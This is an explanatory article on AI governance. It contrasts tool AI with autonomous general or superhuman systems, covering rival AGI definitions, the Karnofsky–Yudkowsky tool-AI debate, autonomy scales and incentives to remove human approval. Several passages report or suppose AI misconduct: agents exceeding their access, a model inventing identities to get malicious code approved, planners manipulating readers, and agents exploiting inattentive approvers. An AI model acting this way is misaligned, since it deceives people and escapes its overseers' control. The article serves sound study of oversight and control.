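# AI as a tool and AI at or above human level as separate governance problems

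## How AI systems differ in ability, breadth and independence

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do mental work, such as recognising a face, planning a route or writing a contract. Some answer questions or carry out tasks that a person sets and can check, and leave the rest to that person. Others, which companies have only partly built, would match or exceed people in most fields and act on their own. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about whether one set of rules can serve for both, and much of the disagreement arises because they have different systems in mind.

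Dividing AI into ordinary and powerful systems is too coarse, because ability, breadth and independence can vary separately depending on how engineers build a system. A chess program can beat every grandmaster but can do nothing else. A chatbot can discuss nearly anything, but it does nothing until someone types.

### From a trained model to an agent

Ordinary software follows instructions that a programmer wrote. Developers of modern AI instead start with a neural network, a mathematical structure whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of numbers (its weights), and adjust those numbers until the network does well on some score. An image recogniser, for example, gives every possible label a probability for each picture, such as 70% for "cat" and 20% for "fox". The score rises with the probability given to the correct label. The training program works out which small changes to the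 weights would have raised the score, makes them, and moves on to the next picture, repeating this a huge number of times. The final weights are the trained model. The developers never write a rule for recognising cats, and nobody can simply read one from the weights.

The language models behind chatbots are trained by the same procedure with a different score. They first learn to predict the next piece of text across a large fraction of everything people have written. Further training then rewards them for giving answers that people prefer and for completing tasks correctly. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) put the training of such models at roughly 10^25 to 10^26 arithmetic operations. (Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI.) Predicting text well takes many skills because the text contains the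 results of many kinds of work, so a single narrow training task produced surprisingly general systems.

On its own, a language model takes in text and produces text. To make it act, developers put a program around it, often called scaffolding. The program sends the model a goal and a description of the available tools, such as a web search, a file editor or a command line. The model's output names a tool and what to do with it. The program carries out that command, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. This loop repeats until the output marks the task as finished or the program reaches a limit. The program can also provide memory by saving notes to a file and feeding them back to the model in the next session.

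None of this requires changing the weights, although developers also train models to use tools better. A company can therefore sell one model both as a chatbot and as the core of an AI agent, a system that chooses and carries out sequences of actions towards a goal with little human direction at each step. Whether the system is a chatbot or an agent depends as much on the tools and permissions people give the model as on the model itself.

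### Three scales

Ability is how well a system does a given task, usually in comparison with people. Generality is how many different kinds of task it can do. Autonomy is how far it acts without a person approving its steps.

A system can rank high in ability, breadth or independence and low in the other two. Aguirre calls AI narrow when its developers train it for one task or a few related tasks. He expects that developers could devise a score for nearly any well-defined task and train a narrow system to beat people at it. Broad systems are unpredictable in a way that narrow ones are not. Nobody can predict the next move of a top chess program, but its output is always a chess move. Aguirre points out that a general-purpose model's individual answers are hard to predict, and so are the fields in which it will work and the kinds of things it will do.

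AI systems range in autonomy from passive systems, which supply information and leave the action to the user, to agents that act with almost no human involvement. Most tool AI, meaning systems that produce results or perform bounded tasks for a person who decides what to do with the output, falls towards the passive end.

The scales are separate but depend on each other, as a calculation by Aguirre shows. If a job has 20 steps and every step must be right, a system that is 97% reliable at each step finishes the job only about half the time (0.97^20 ≈ 0.54). For a job of 200 steps, the same odds require about 99.65% reliability per step. The calculation assumes that one mistake ruins the job, so a system that notices and repairs its own mistakes will do better. Still, it helps explain why models could pass examinations before anyone could trust them with a project.

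Human-level AGI (artificial general intelligence) is a system about as capable as skilled people across most cognitive (as opposed to physical) tasks. Superintelligence is a system far more capable than people in nearly all fields. A superhuman system is any general system above human level, whether slightly or far above it. A program that is superhuman only at chess does not qualify, because it is not general. The table places six examples on these scales, including two systems that do not exist.

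| System | Ability | Generality | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route planner in a phone | Superhuman at finding quick routes | One task | Low: the driver decides whether to follow the route |
| Protein-structure predictor | Superhuman at predicting the shape of a protein from its sequence | One family of tasks | Low: a scientist receives the structure and decides what to do with it |
| Chatbot | From poor to expert, depending on the task | Very broad | Low: it answers, and the user acts |
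| Current coding agent | Expert at much programming work, with lapses | Broad within software, uneven outside it | Medium to high: it plans, edits and tests over many steps, and a person may see only the result |
| Remote worker (hypothetical) | Skilled professional | Nearly any job that people do at a computer | High: it takes on a project for weeks and reports back |
| Superintelligence (hypothetical) | Far above the best people and organisations | Nearly all fields | Open in most definitions, though most writers assume it is high |

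A coding agent is hard to classify because its developers can quickly change how independently it works. They can require a person's approval before each command or drop that requirement, while the agent's ability and breadth stay the same. A rule that classified systems by model alone would put both versions in the same category.

### Rival definitions of AGI

Aguirre defines AGI by the same three properties. He expands the acronym as "autonomous general intelligence" and says full AGI must combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence (his word for ability), each at or above the level of top human experts. He acknowledges that this is a very high standard, since no single person meets it. A full AGI would have the combined abilities of a large group of leading experts. He ranks two kinds of system below this level: "human-competitive" systems, which perform a broad range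 of tasks at an average human level, and "expert-competitive" systems, which do most tasks at an expert level but with limited autonomy. His table labels expert-competitive systems partial AGI, and many people would already call them AGI. He defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms collective human expertise.

He chose the definition to support a policy. He argues in his essay that people should not build systems that combine all three properties and should build strong tools instead. Under his definition, developers can avoid the danger by limiting any one of the three. The drawback is that a system of very high ability and breadth that waits for approval at every step does not count as full AGI, even though a change of settings can make it one.

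In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind left autonomy out of their definition of AGI. They graded systems by performance against skilled adults: "emerging" (equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better), "competent" (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults), "expert" (the 90th), "virtuoso" (the 99th) and "superhuman" (better than everyone). They graded narrow and general systems separately, so a protein predictor could be "superhuman" as a narrow system while the chatbots of 2023 were only "emerging" as general ones. They thought "competent" AGI came closest to what most people had meant by the term. They graded autonomy on its own scale, from AI as a tool to AI as an agent, because they regarded it as a choice people make about deployment. Greater ability makes more autonomy possible but doesn't require it.

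In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as a system that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score systems on ten areas of mental ability taken from the psychology of human intelligence testing. Each area counts for 10%, and the ten include general knowledge, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, visual processing and the storing of new long-term memories. They gave GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, a score of 27%, and GPT-5, from August 2025, a little under 60%. GPT-5's scores in individual areas are more informative than its total, because it got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing but zero for storing new memories.

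Definitions of AGI differ on how to assess the memory of late-2026 agents, many of which keep notes in files and read them back later. Morris and colleagues grade what a system can do and disregard how it does it, so an agent that finishes a long project with the help of its notes gets credit for the project. If it also beats the median professional at most other tasks, including learning new skills, it counts as a competent AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues treat notes and very long inputs as ways around a missing ability. On their scale, the same agent could still lose the whole 10% for memory and fall short of AGI, however well it did elsewhere.

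Aguirre's test gives a different result again. In March 2025 he could still describe general systems as mostly loyal assistants that take no action on their own. ChinaTechNews (2026), in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, listed two cases from the following year that do not fit this description. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal without authorisation, and in August it came out that an Anthropic model had invented identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code. Two incidents do not measure a system's general level or show how often the same systems fail at dull work. They do count as movement along Aguirre's autonomy scale, but they would not change a score by Hendrycks and colleagues, because autonomy is not one of the ten areas.

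At least one definition of AGI leaves out abilities. According to leaked documents that Aguirre mentions, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft defined AGI as AI that generates $100 billion in revenue for OpenAI, which a very good chatbot could do.

### Why "human level" is ambiguous

Most of these definitions compare AI systems with people, and Aguirre sees two problems with that. First, people differ enormously in how well they do any given kind of mental work, so on the same task a system can be better than the average adult, worse than the average professional and far worse than the best specialist. Second, intelligence has many dimensions, and strengths that tend to go together in a person need not go together in a machine. A person who can prove hard theorems can usually also remember what a colleague asked for last week, but GPT-5's scores are a reason not to assume the same of a model.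 By the time a system reaches human level at its weakest skill, it will probably have long surpassed that level at others, so a system that is exactly human-level at everything may never exist.

The number of copies also matters, because a firm that has trained one human-level system can run many copies of it at once. Aguirre estimates that a model needs 10^15 to 10^16 operations per second to process text at human speed. Hardware that performs 10^26 operations in a hundred days runs at about 10^19 per second. Leaving aside memory and other practical limits, the machines that trained such a model could therefore run roughly one thousand to ten thousand copies of it at human speed. Aguirre calls his figure very rough and notes that efficiency gains had already lowered it, which raises the number of copies. Ten thousand remote workers of average skill, who share what they know and never sleep,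 would be closer to a new company than to one new employee.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds whose joint performance, across many general fields, far outstrips anything that exists now. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, in the way that people are smarter than other animals. The first two don't require a mind better than a human one, so a developer could approach them with a human-level system and a great deal of hardware. This makes the distance between AGI and superintelligence shorter than their definitions suggest. Quality superintelligence would require a further advance in the models themselves.

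### One official word for all of it

Since September 2026 the US administration has used "super intelligence" for every system in the table above. President Donald Trump proposed the change to the UN General Assembly on September 22, arguing that the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake (MeriTalk, *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*). A week later he signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents (full text in Hindustan Times, *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*).

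The order defines "super intelligence" using an existing statute's definition of AI. Mondaq, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, summarised that definition as a machine-based system that, for objectives set by people, can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. Six days before the order, Roll Call, in *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), reported on a proposal in Congress to ban superintelligence as one type of AI. Under the order's definition, that ban would also cover route planners such as satellite navigation.

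International texts now carry the same ambiguity. After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council confirmed the same agreement as a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as ChinaTechNews reported from both texts. Xinhua, in *Urgent* (2026), likewise wrote only of artificial intelligence. Mint, in *US-China AI hotline?*, quoted China's foreign ministry as saying that it "respects the US side's wording", which stops short of adopting it. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of new risks to manage "as SI advances", as The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). "SI" in that phrase could mean chatbots, agents or something beyond both.

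The order has had little legal effect so far. *What's In A Name?* (2026), a note from the law firm Arnold & Porter, pointed out that the order changes no statute and imposes nothing on private parties. It did start a 60-day process for drafting a new federal definition, which only Congress could enact. The draft has to reflect the capabilities that the order ascribes to "frontier systems", the most capable general systems of the day. The American term might therefore come to cover a narrower class of systems, and it would then mean different things in documents from different years. The term may also spread beyond the government. Trump announced in late November that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what listed companies tell investors, would make the term mandatory, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’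 term* (2026). Neither the commission nor the White House gave details.

Legal definitions determine who must follow a rule. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review that collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, describes a failure it calls governance misspecification, in which the term used in a rule stops tracking what lawmakers cared about. In the 1990s, American export controls set a limit for "high-performance computers" at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Chips improved so quickly that officials had to revise the limit six times within a decade, and the controls still grew less effective. The review also notes that courts in many countries give an undefined term its ordinary meaning, which may differ from the experts' meaning. If a government teaches the public to call every AI system a super intelligence, that term's ordinary meaning may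 change too.

### Governance, control and alignment

Governance includes statutes and regulations, which courts and agencies enforce. It also includes technical standards, such as those of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which are often voluntary until a law or contract refers to them. Companies write their own policies on what to test before a release and when to hold one back. States can bind each other by treaty or agree to something looser, as the United States and China did with their dialogue. These forms of governance overlap. On the day of the renaming order, the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the president on controls and audits for frontier models. Arnold & Porter warned that such commitments can come to shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed.

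All these instruments try to secure control, alignment or both, which people easily confuse. Control is people's ability to set what a system does, check it, and correct or stop it. Alignment is how closely a system's aims match those its makers or users intend. An agent with bad aims is badly aligned but well under control if it runs on a machine with no network connection and an operator ready to switch it off. A system that ran a country's power grid faultlessly but that nobody could switch off would not be under control, though it would be well aligned for as long as its aims stayed good.

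Engineers can test control fairly directly by trying to stop the system and seeing whether it stops. Alignment is harder to establish because they can observe only the system's behaviour. Aguirre compares the problem to an employee who follows every order but has no commitment to the organisation's mission. He distinguishes making a system behave well consistently from the deeper task of making it care about what people want. By "care" he means only that people would have strong enough reason to bet their lives on it.

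AI systems also differ in whose intentions they follow. Aguirre's range runs from the obedient system, which does what its user asks, to what he calls a sovereign system, which follows its own goals and constraints while acting broadly in the interest of humanity. Most designs that people would accept fall between the two, where control and alignment can conflict. For example, a system that refuses to help its user break into a hospital's network is less under that user's control but better aligned with everyone else.

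## What makes an AI system a tool

Calling an AI system a tool suggests that a person decides what happens and the system helps. A planning program can fit that description even if it does nearly all of the thinking, and people have argued about such programs since at least 2011. In May and June of that year, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, discussed the Singularity Institute. The institute was a small research group that studied "friendly AI", meaning AI with goals that would be good for people. In *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), they disagreed about whether a very capable system would need to act in the world at all.

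Tallinn feared a system that improved itself too fast for people to react. Karnofsky thought that a computer able to calculate how the world would respond to different actions could report the results and do nothing else. He cited arithmetic as a precedent, since computers overtook people at it almost overnight without rewriting their own code. Programmers gave them procedures that people already understood, and the hardware ran those procedures faster. He thought computers might overtake people at prediction in the same way.

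### A planner that only reports

Karnofsky's model was Google Maps. The user enters a destination, and the program returns directions and a map of where they lead. If the user would rather take a different road, the program works out a new route. It doesn't drive the car. Karnofsky imagined a general version that would plan any project in the way Maps plans a trip, and he wrote a sketch of its code. In plain words, the sketch runs as follows:

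1. Turn the user's request into a scoring rule, which gives every outcome a number for how well it meets the request.
2. Take the possible actions one at a time.
3. Predict the outcome of each action from a fixed set of data.
4. Score that outcome.
5. If the score beats the best one so far, keep this action as the leader.
6. When no actions remain, report the leader.

Suppose a user asks for the quickest way to the airport. Line 1 produces a rule that gives shorter trips higher scores. Line 3 predicts that three possible routes would take 40, 32 and 35 minutes, and line 6 displays the 32-minute route. Karnofsky thought that in the general version, only the prediction in line 3 would have to go beyond what people and computers could already do. Line 1 would need only a human-level understanding of what the user wants. Line 6 would break the plan into parts and show the predicted effects at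 different times and under different conditions.

Tallinn worried mainly about line 3. He said that simply assuming a prediction function good enough for general intelligence hides all the potential problems. He asked what such a system would do with a very hard question, such as a famous open problem in mathematics, and what would guarantee that its computation had no harmful side effects. Karnofsky replied that a program comparing several actions must estimate their consequences without performing them, as people do when they think ahead. He could not see how applying a formula to fixed data would interfere with the world.

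Tallinn also pointed out that somebody could write a short "master program" that repeatedly called the planner and carried out whatever it recommended. In his example, the program repeatedly queried the planner for which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. The combination would act even though the planner itself was unchanged. Karnofsky agreed that such an extension was probably easy, but he expected people to hold back until they were very confident that it was safe. The scaffolding that turns a language model into an agent is a master program of this kind.

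Neither man thought a planner was safe just because it only reported its plans. Karnofsky called such a planner enormously dangerous because it would help its users get whatever they wanted, and he worried most about someone using it to take over the world. He thought it would be safe with a well-meaning user who let others impose checks.

A year later Karnofsky published a critique of the Singularity Institute, in which he reduced the difference between a tool and an agent to a difference between two procedures. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012) reprints the passage.

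| | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Calculate which action would score highest on a chosen measure, given the existing data | The same calculation |
| Step 2 | Show the user that action, its likely intermediate effects and other actions that score well | Carry out the action |

Neither step of the tool procedure is an instruction to make the score high in the real world. Karnofsky therefore thought that saying such a program "wants" anything was a category error, and he saw no reason to expect it to give deceptive reports. It might misread a question and rank the wrong action first, but that would be an ordinary mistake. If it needed more data, it could recommend collecting some, and people could automate parts of that work after seeing them succeed.

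All of this depends on programmers being able to separate the calculation from the execution, a condition Karnofsky stated himself. In today's agents, they can do this in the scaffolding but not inside the model, because no programmer wrote code there to score plans.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, accepted that a planner of this kind might be the best design. But in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), he denied that leaving out the execution step removed most of the difficulty.

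Yudkowsky began with the loop over all possible actions. No computer could finish it for a real project, because there are far too many plans. Even a route planner skips most routes by estimating which partial routes look promising, and faster methods settle for a route that is close to the best. Search can be hard even when prediction is perfect. Anyone can work out exactly what a sequence of turns will do to a Rubik's Cube, yet by his account it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. The plan that a general planner returned would therefore depend on which plans its search method found easily, as well as on the user's request. The user never chose that method and may not know how it slants the results.

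This rules out the sketch as a working program, but it doesn't show that the planner would have aims in the world. Google Maps also searches by a criterion, and nobody fears it. A participant in *Superintelligence 16: Tool AIs*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, suggested that its only "goal" is to put the right pixels on a screen. The comparison gets weaker as the search gets broader. Another participant cited a risk described in research on learned optimisation, that a search for a good program can find one that pursues its own aim. Modern training is such a search. An inspector would therefore need to know how engineers produced the system, as well as whether it has an execution step.

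Yudkowsky's next premise is that people cannot vet plans they do not understand. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue might recommend a pawn move, but the full reason for the move would be a tree of billions of possible continuations. A planner might name a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and no biologist could tell from the sequence that the protein would fold as predicted. After a dozen such answers, the user is trusting the planner without being able to check it. Stuart Armstrong similarly argued in *Tools versus agents* that the best plan for a large goal would be a long series of emails, payments and computer commands, which the user would have to judge by the planner's own summary. Making that summary trustworthy would then be nearly the whole problem.

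Karnofsky replied in the comments under Yudkowsky's article that people cannot follow the calculations inside Google Maps either, but the map lets them see what the directions would do. Developers could build similar displays for a general planner, he suggested, including a fixed program that answers questions about a plan's effects. They could keep adjusting the scoring rule until the plans looked safe, and only then carry one out with separate software. Yudkowsky responded that every plan has countless effects, so the display needs a way to pick out the ones people care about. A plan to free up computer storage might overwrite everyone's music collection, and a planner with no information about the value of music might not list that as an effect.

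This premise matters more for some plans than for others, since checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Anyone can test a solution to a Rubik's Cube by turning the cube, and a laboratory can make the protein and see how it folds. A ten-year plan for a national economy is much harder to check, because nobody can try it and then start again.

Yudkowsky's remaining premise is that a report can influence its reader. In an example he took from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the planner reports that death is certain and near. The patient despairs and commits suicide. The disease is gone and the treatment cost nothing, so the report was a complete success by the literal scoring rule. Armstrong extended the argument to plans that unfold over time. People stop a plan when they see it going wrong, so a planner that predicts their reactions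 will favour plans that they cannot stop or will not want to stop until it is too late.

Karnofsky's design guards against this. In his sketch, the planner scores each action as if somebody had carried it out, and a fixed routine displays the highest-scoring action. The score ignores how the display affects its reader, so nothing in the calculation favours a manipulative report. The defence works only if developers build the system that way, and developers of today's chatbots have not. They train models on the answers that people prefer, which makes the reader's reaction part of the score. A model trained this way can learn to flatter its users without any plan to manipulate them.

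Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's claim that practically all software can run as a tool and usually does. Computers reallocate memory without a user's approval, cars adjust their own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. Most drivers would still call a car's fuel controller part of a tool, though it acts without approval, so they evidently don't define a tool by Karnofsky's second step.

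### Three meanings of one word

Bostrom's classification distinguishes some of the things that the word "tool" conflates. *Superintelligence 15* (2014), a reading guide to his book, describes an oracle as a system that only answers questions, a genie as one that carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next, and a sovereign as one that acts on its own in pursuit of objectives that may be long-term. By these definitions, a pocket calculator is a narrow oracle, and an AI system that did an office job without supervision would count as a sovereign.

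Those three types differ in what the system does for people. Bostrom defines a tool by how it works inside, as a system not designed to show goal-directed behaviour. An oracle can therefore be either a tool, if it works like a calculator, or an agent confined to answering questions. In 2011 Karnofsky described his planner as a form of oracle, but in 2012 he distinguished the two because the writers he had read pictured an oracle as an agent trapped in a box or as a system with a carefully designed goal of being helpful. The wider definition of an oracle in *Superintelligence 15* would include his planner, as would the one in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, which covers any AI that only answers questions.

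Bostrom thought that each type could more or less emulate the others. An oracle becomes part of a genie when somebody follows its instructions exactly. A genie that previews its actions and waits for consent gives its owner the same chance to refuse as an oracle gives its reader. According to *Superintelligence 15*, the future is too large for a preview to describe in full, so the genie has to select what to mention. If it is wrong about its owner's values and has no information about how it is wrong, it may leave out the detail that would have made the owner refuse.

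People who call an AI system a tool may mean that it only reports, that it has no goals of its own, or that a person can direct and check it. One of these claims can be true of a system when the others are not. *Superintelligence 15* describes a hypothetical program that continually reads scientific papers and writes accurate popular books, without trying to do this more efficiently or to bring about any particular result. The program has no goals of its own, but nobody directs its daily work. A confined agent may have goals that its makers never intended, even if it only reports answers to questions. An industrial robot does far more than report, but factory staff can direct it, inspect its work and cut its power.

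### Tools that act under human control

Aguirre's account of tools depends mainly on whether people can direct and check them. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, he uses "Tool AI" for systems that people can control and that do not combine high autonomy, generality and ability. He sees the fewest problems in systems that are high in only one of these, such as a bot that bids in auctions, a small language model or the Go program AlphaGo. Systems that combine two are more useful and riskier. He accepts that a tool can be dangerous, and compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger. The saw can hurt people badly, but it isn't inherently unsafe in the way the tiger is.

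For Aguirre, meaningful human control has two parts. Developers should design the system so that people stay closely involved and make the key decisions themselves. Where the system acts alone, a guarantee should limit what it can do. By a guarantee he means a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it, as engineers already supply for other dangerous equipment. Mathematicians can sometimes go further and prove that a program has a given property, for example that a person can always shut it down. So far this works for short programs and simple properties. Aguirre hopes it can be extended to complex AI systems, but he calls that goal very ambitious.

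The two halves of Aguirre's account can conflict. He lists smart, general but passive oracles among the useful tools because they lack autonomy. But if a passive oracle is capable enough, its users may be unable to judge its answers, and then they are no longer really making the key decisions. Aguirre partly addresses this case by saying only that tools are probably manageable as long as they stay close in power to the leading systems of 2025, when he was writing.

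*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, offers a finer scale for systems that act. Like Morris and colleagues, it treats autonomy as a choice separate from ability. It illustrates this with the same research task given to one agent at five levels of autonomy, with the model and tools unchanged.

| Level | User's role | Who plans | How the user takes part |
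|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user | Calls on the agent for help and approves its suggestions before it acts on them |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both | Edits the plan, shares out the work and can take over the agent's part at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent, with advice | Gives feedback, asks for changes and pauses the work, but may be unable to take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent | Supplies passwords, clears obstacles and signs off consequential actions |
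| 5 | Observer | The agent | Reads the activity logs and can switch the agent off |

The essay separates autonomy from agency, which is the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but high autonomy if it runs all day in the background. Another agent may have dozens of powerful tools and still stop regularly to ask for feedback. A regulator can limit the tools, the autonomy or both.

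Approval at level 4 can become a formality, because users who see one request after another may stop reading them. The essay warns that a misaligned agent could exploit this inattention to get risky actions approved. In another of its examples, a level 5 agent that can earn money on its own poses similar risks to a level 4 agent that can do so after a single click, although only the level 5 agent would pass a test of unassisted performance.

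The essay proposes that independent bodies use the scale to certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. Examiners would let the agent try a set of tasks alone, then add human help in stages until it reached a required success rate. An agent that succeeded alone would count as level 5. This procedure partly undoes the separation of autonomy from ability. A stronger model needs less help, so it would tend to get a higher rating than a weaker one even if the developer meant to run both under the same supervision.

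### Four hard cases

A self-driving car fails the test that a tool only reports, because it steers and brakes. Whether it has goals of its own depends on what the phrase means. It searches for a safe path to a destination, but the passenger chose the destination and the search ends on arrival. A commenter on *Superintelligence 15* listed self-driving cars as sovereigns, while a taxi that waits for its next address looks more like a genie. The passenger can direct the car and see roughly whether it is going the right way. Nobody can approve each use of the brakes, so the manufacturer and regulators must do most of the checking, and they can study crash records over millions of kilometres. Together, these checks give people reasonably good control of a narrow system, and a definition of a tool that excluded every system that acts would overlook that control.

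A recommender system, which picks the next video or post for each user, only displays a list, so it counts as a tool if a tool need only report results rather than act on them. But the company that runs it typically sets it to increase some measure, such as viewing time, that the viewer neither chose nor sees. One participant in *Superintelligence 16: Tool AIs* imagined a similar future for Google Maps, in which it gives drivers different routes to reduce congestion and learns from where they go and where they stop. Each driver asks for a route and gets one that serves a goal for all drivers together, and the route might favour roads past shops where that driver likes to stop. Such a system is a tool for the company, which can adjust and test it, but much less of one for the driver or viewer, who can only accept or reject each suggestion. A claim that a person can direct and check a system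 is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which person.

A coding agent that follows its instructions faithfully still does more than report, because it runs commands and changes files. Its main goal comes from the user, though it sets many smaller ones along the way, such as making a failing test pass. How well the user can direct and check it depends on the user's skill and on how the agent's work goes live. A programmer who reads each change before it goes live and can restore the old version has a tool in a strong sense. Someone who cannot read code and lets the same agent publish directly can check only whether the result seems to do what they asked. They would miss a hidden security hole, even if the agent had followed every instruction.

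A system that writes a plan too complex for its reader to check is the reverse of the self-driving car. It may only print text and have no goals. The reader is free to follow or reject the plan but has no good basis for deciding. Some defenders of Karnofsky have replied that he had more transparent systems in mind. One commenter on *Tools versus agents* thought he was imagining a planner much less powerful than Armstrong's, whose reasoning people could inspect. On that reading, Karnofsky and his critics were partly talking about different systems, and his design is a tool at least as much because it is transparent as because it doesn't carry out its plans.

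### Which meaning matters for governance

Regulators could check most easily whether a system only reports, because they can look at what its software has permission to do. This test is useful as one safeguard among others, but it is a poor definition of a tool because it misclassifies hard cases. It would exempt the recommender and the unreadable plan from rules on agents, and it would treat a car's automatic braking as an agent.

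Goals are much harder to inspect. Karnofsky noted that one could fit a utility function to any set of actions, so an observer can describe almost anything as pursuing a goal. Such a description is useful to a regulator only if it predicts how the system will behave in new situations, and nobody can yet make that prediction reliably from a model's weights. Researchers still need to study goals to judge alignment, but a court would find it difficult to apply a legal category that depended on a system having no goals.

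Direction and checking matter most for governance because they concern control itself, and an inspector can investigate them in a particular use. The inspector can find out who sets the task, whether that person can tell a bad result from a good one before it takes effect, and whether they can reject the result or stop the system. The answers depend on the system, the user and the task together, so lawmakers cannot classify a model once for all its uses. The test also does not address misuse, since a malicious user can direct and check a system very well, which is why Karnofsky's planner was dangerous.

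A highly capable system that only reports can fail this test without deceiving anyone. A weak chess player who relays a strong engine's moves can refuse any of them, but he cannot tell which to refuse, and overruling the engine will usually make his position worse. After enough games he has good reason to stop overruling it. A minister whose planner has outperformed her advisers for years would be in a similar position, and she would also rely mainly on the planner's own summaries to learn what its plans involve. If rival governments followed their planners immediately, each week she spent checking would also put her government at a disadvantage.

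The same planner could still be a tool for other questions. If she asked it for a mathematical proof, it could write the proof in a formal language, and a small, separate program that people understand could check every line. She could then know that the proof was valid without following the reasoning or trusting the planner.

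## Why tools are turned into agents, and designs meant to prevent it

A person checking results is slower and costs more than a program such as a proof checker, so an organisation that employs one has a reason to stop requiring that person's approval. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that this pressure will lead people to replace most tools with agents. He thinks agents will outcompete tools because they are worth more to their owners and will also be more intelligent.

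### The cost of waiting for approval

Gwern's economic argument starts from Amdahl's law, the rule in computer engineering that the slowest part of a process limits the gain from speeding up the rest. Suppose a person's approval takes half the time between a price change and a trading firm's order. Even with infinitely fast software, the firm could at most double its speed as long as it needed that approval.

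As the software improves, the person checking its work accounts for a larger share of the delay. If a program drafts a contract in ten minutes and a lawyer checks it in ten, removing the lawyer halves the total time. If a later version drafts the contract in one minute, removing the lawyer cuts the total from eleven minutes to one. The firm then has a much stronger incentive to drop the check, even though the lawyer works as fast as before.

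People also make mistakes. In "advanced chess", where each player gets help from a program, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players who were not grandmasters won by picking among moves that programs suggested. From about 2007, by Gwern's account, players increasingly won because their human opponent made a mistake, sometimes just by clicking on the wrong square. Chess is a favourable case for removing the person because every game has a clear result and a program can play millions of them for practice, neither of which is true in a hospital.

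Gwern adds that buyers usually want an outcome and only settle for advice. A traveller, for example, wants to reach her destination, but even with perfect directions she still has to drive. He accepts that regulation or fear of rare disasters could slow or even stop the switch to agents. Knight Capital, a trading firm, had such a disaster when its software lost money faster than the staff could find the fault. But he doubts that a high-speed trading firm could keep many people in the loop and stay profitable.

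### Choosing what to learn

Gwern's argument about intelligence would apply even if approval were instant and free. He claims that a system learns faster and answers better if it can choose what to compute, look up or try.

Suppose a laboratory wants to find the temperature at which a plastic fails, to within a thousandth of the possible range. If it tests samples at random temperatures, it needs on the order of a thousand tests. If it chooses each temperature after seeing the previous result, it can halve the remaining range each time by testing the middle, so ten tests are enough (2^10 = 1,024). In the general form Gwern cites, choosing examples this way reduces the number needed for an error of ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

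He finds similar choices at every level of machine learning. Many networks choose which parts of an input to focus on, and some also choose how long to keep computing. During training, a system can pick the examples it will learn most from. AlphaGo reached professional strength at Go by learning to predict the moves in human games, but it became superhuman only after playing against itself, which took it into positions absent from the human games.

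Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent is never worse than the best tool. An agent can choose to do nothing except answer questions, which makes it a tool. It can therefore match any tool, and it will do better wherever acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless. It also shows only what is possible, and a company might still build a mediocre agent, or a good one that it has no way to trust.

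Much of Gwern's evidence uses the word "action" too broadly. An image recogniser that processes a blurred corner a second time directs extra computation there, but it pursues nothing in the world, and a doctor can use its answer exactly as before. The laboratory needs only a rule for choosing the next temperature, and a technician can run the test. Gwern's examples do show that a capable system has to make some choices. But they support letting it act on its own in the world mainly where useful information comes from acting quickly and often, as when a robot learns to grip or a coding agent runs a program to see whether it works.

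### How little has to be added

Turning a tool into an agent takes little work, as Tallinn's "master program" showed in 2011. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the same conversion for a model designed to have no goals. A user asks the model what an agent would do to reach some goal, and ordinary scaffolding carries out the answer and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model needs no memory of its own because this growing text of questions and results serves that purpose.

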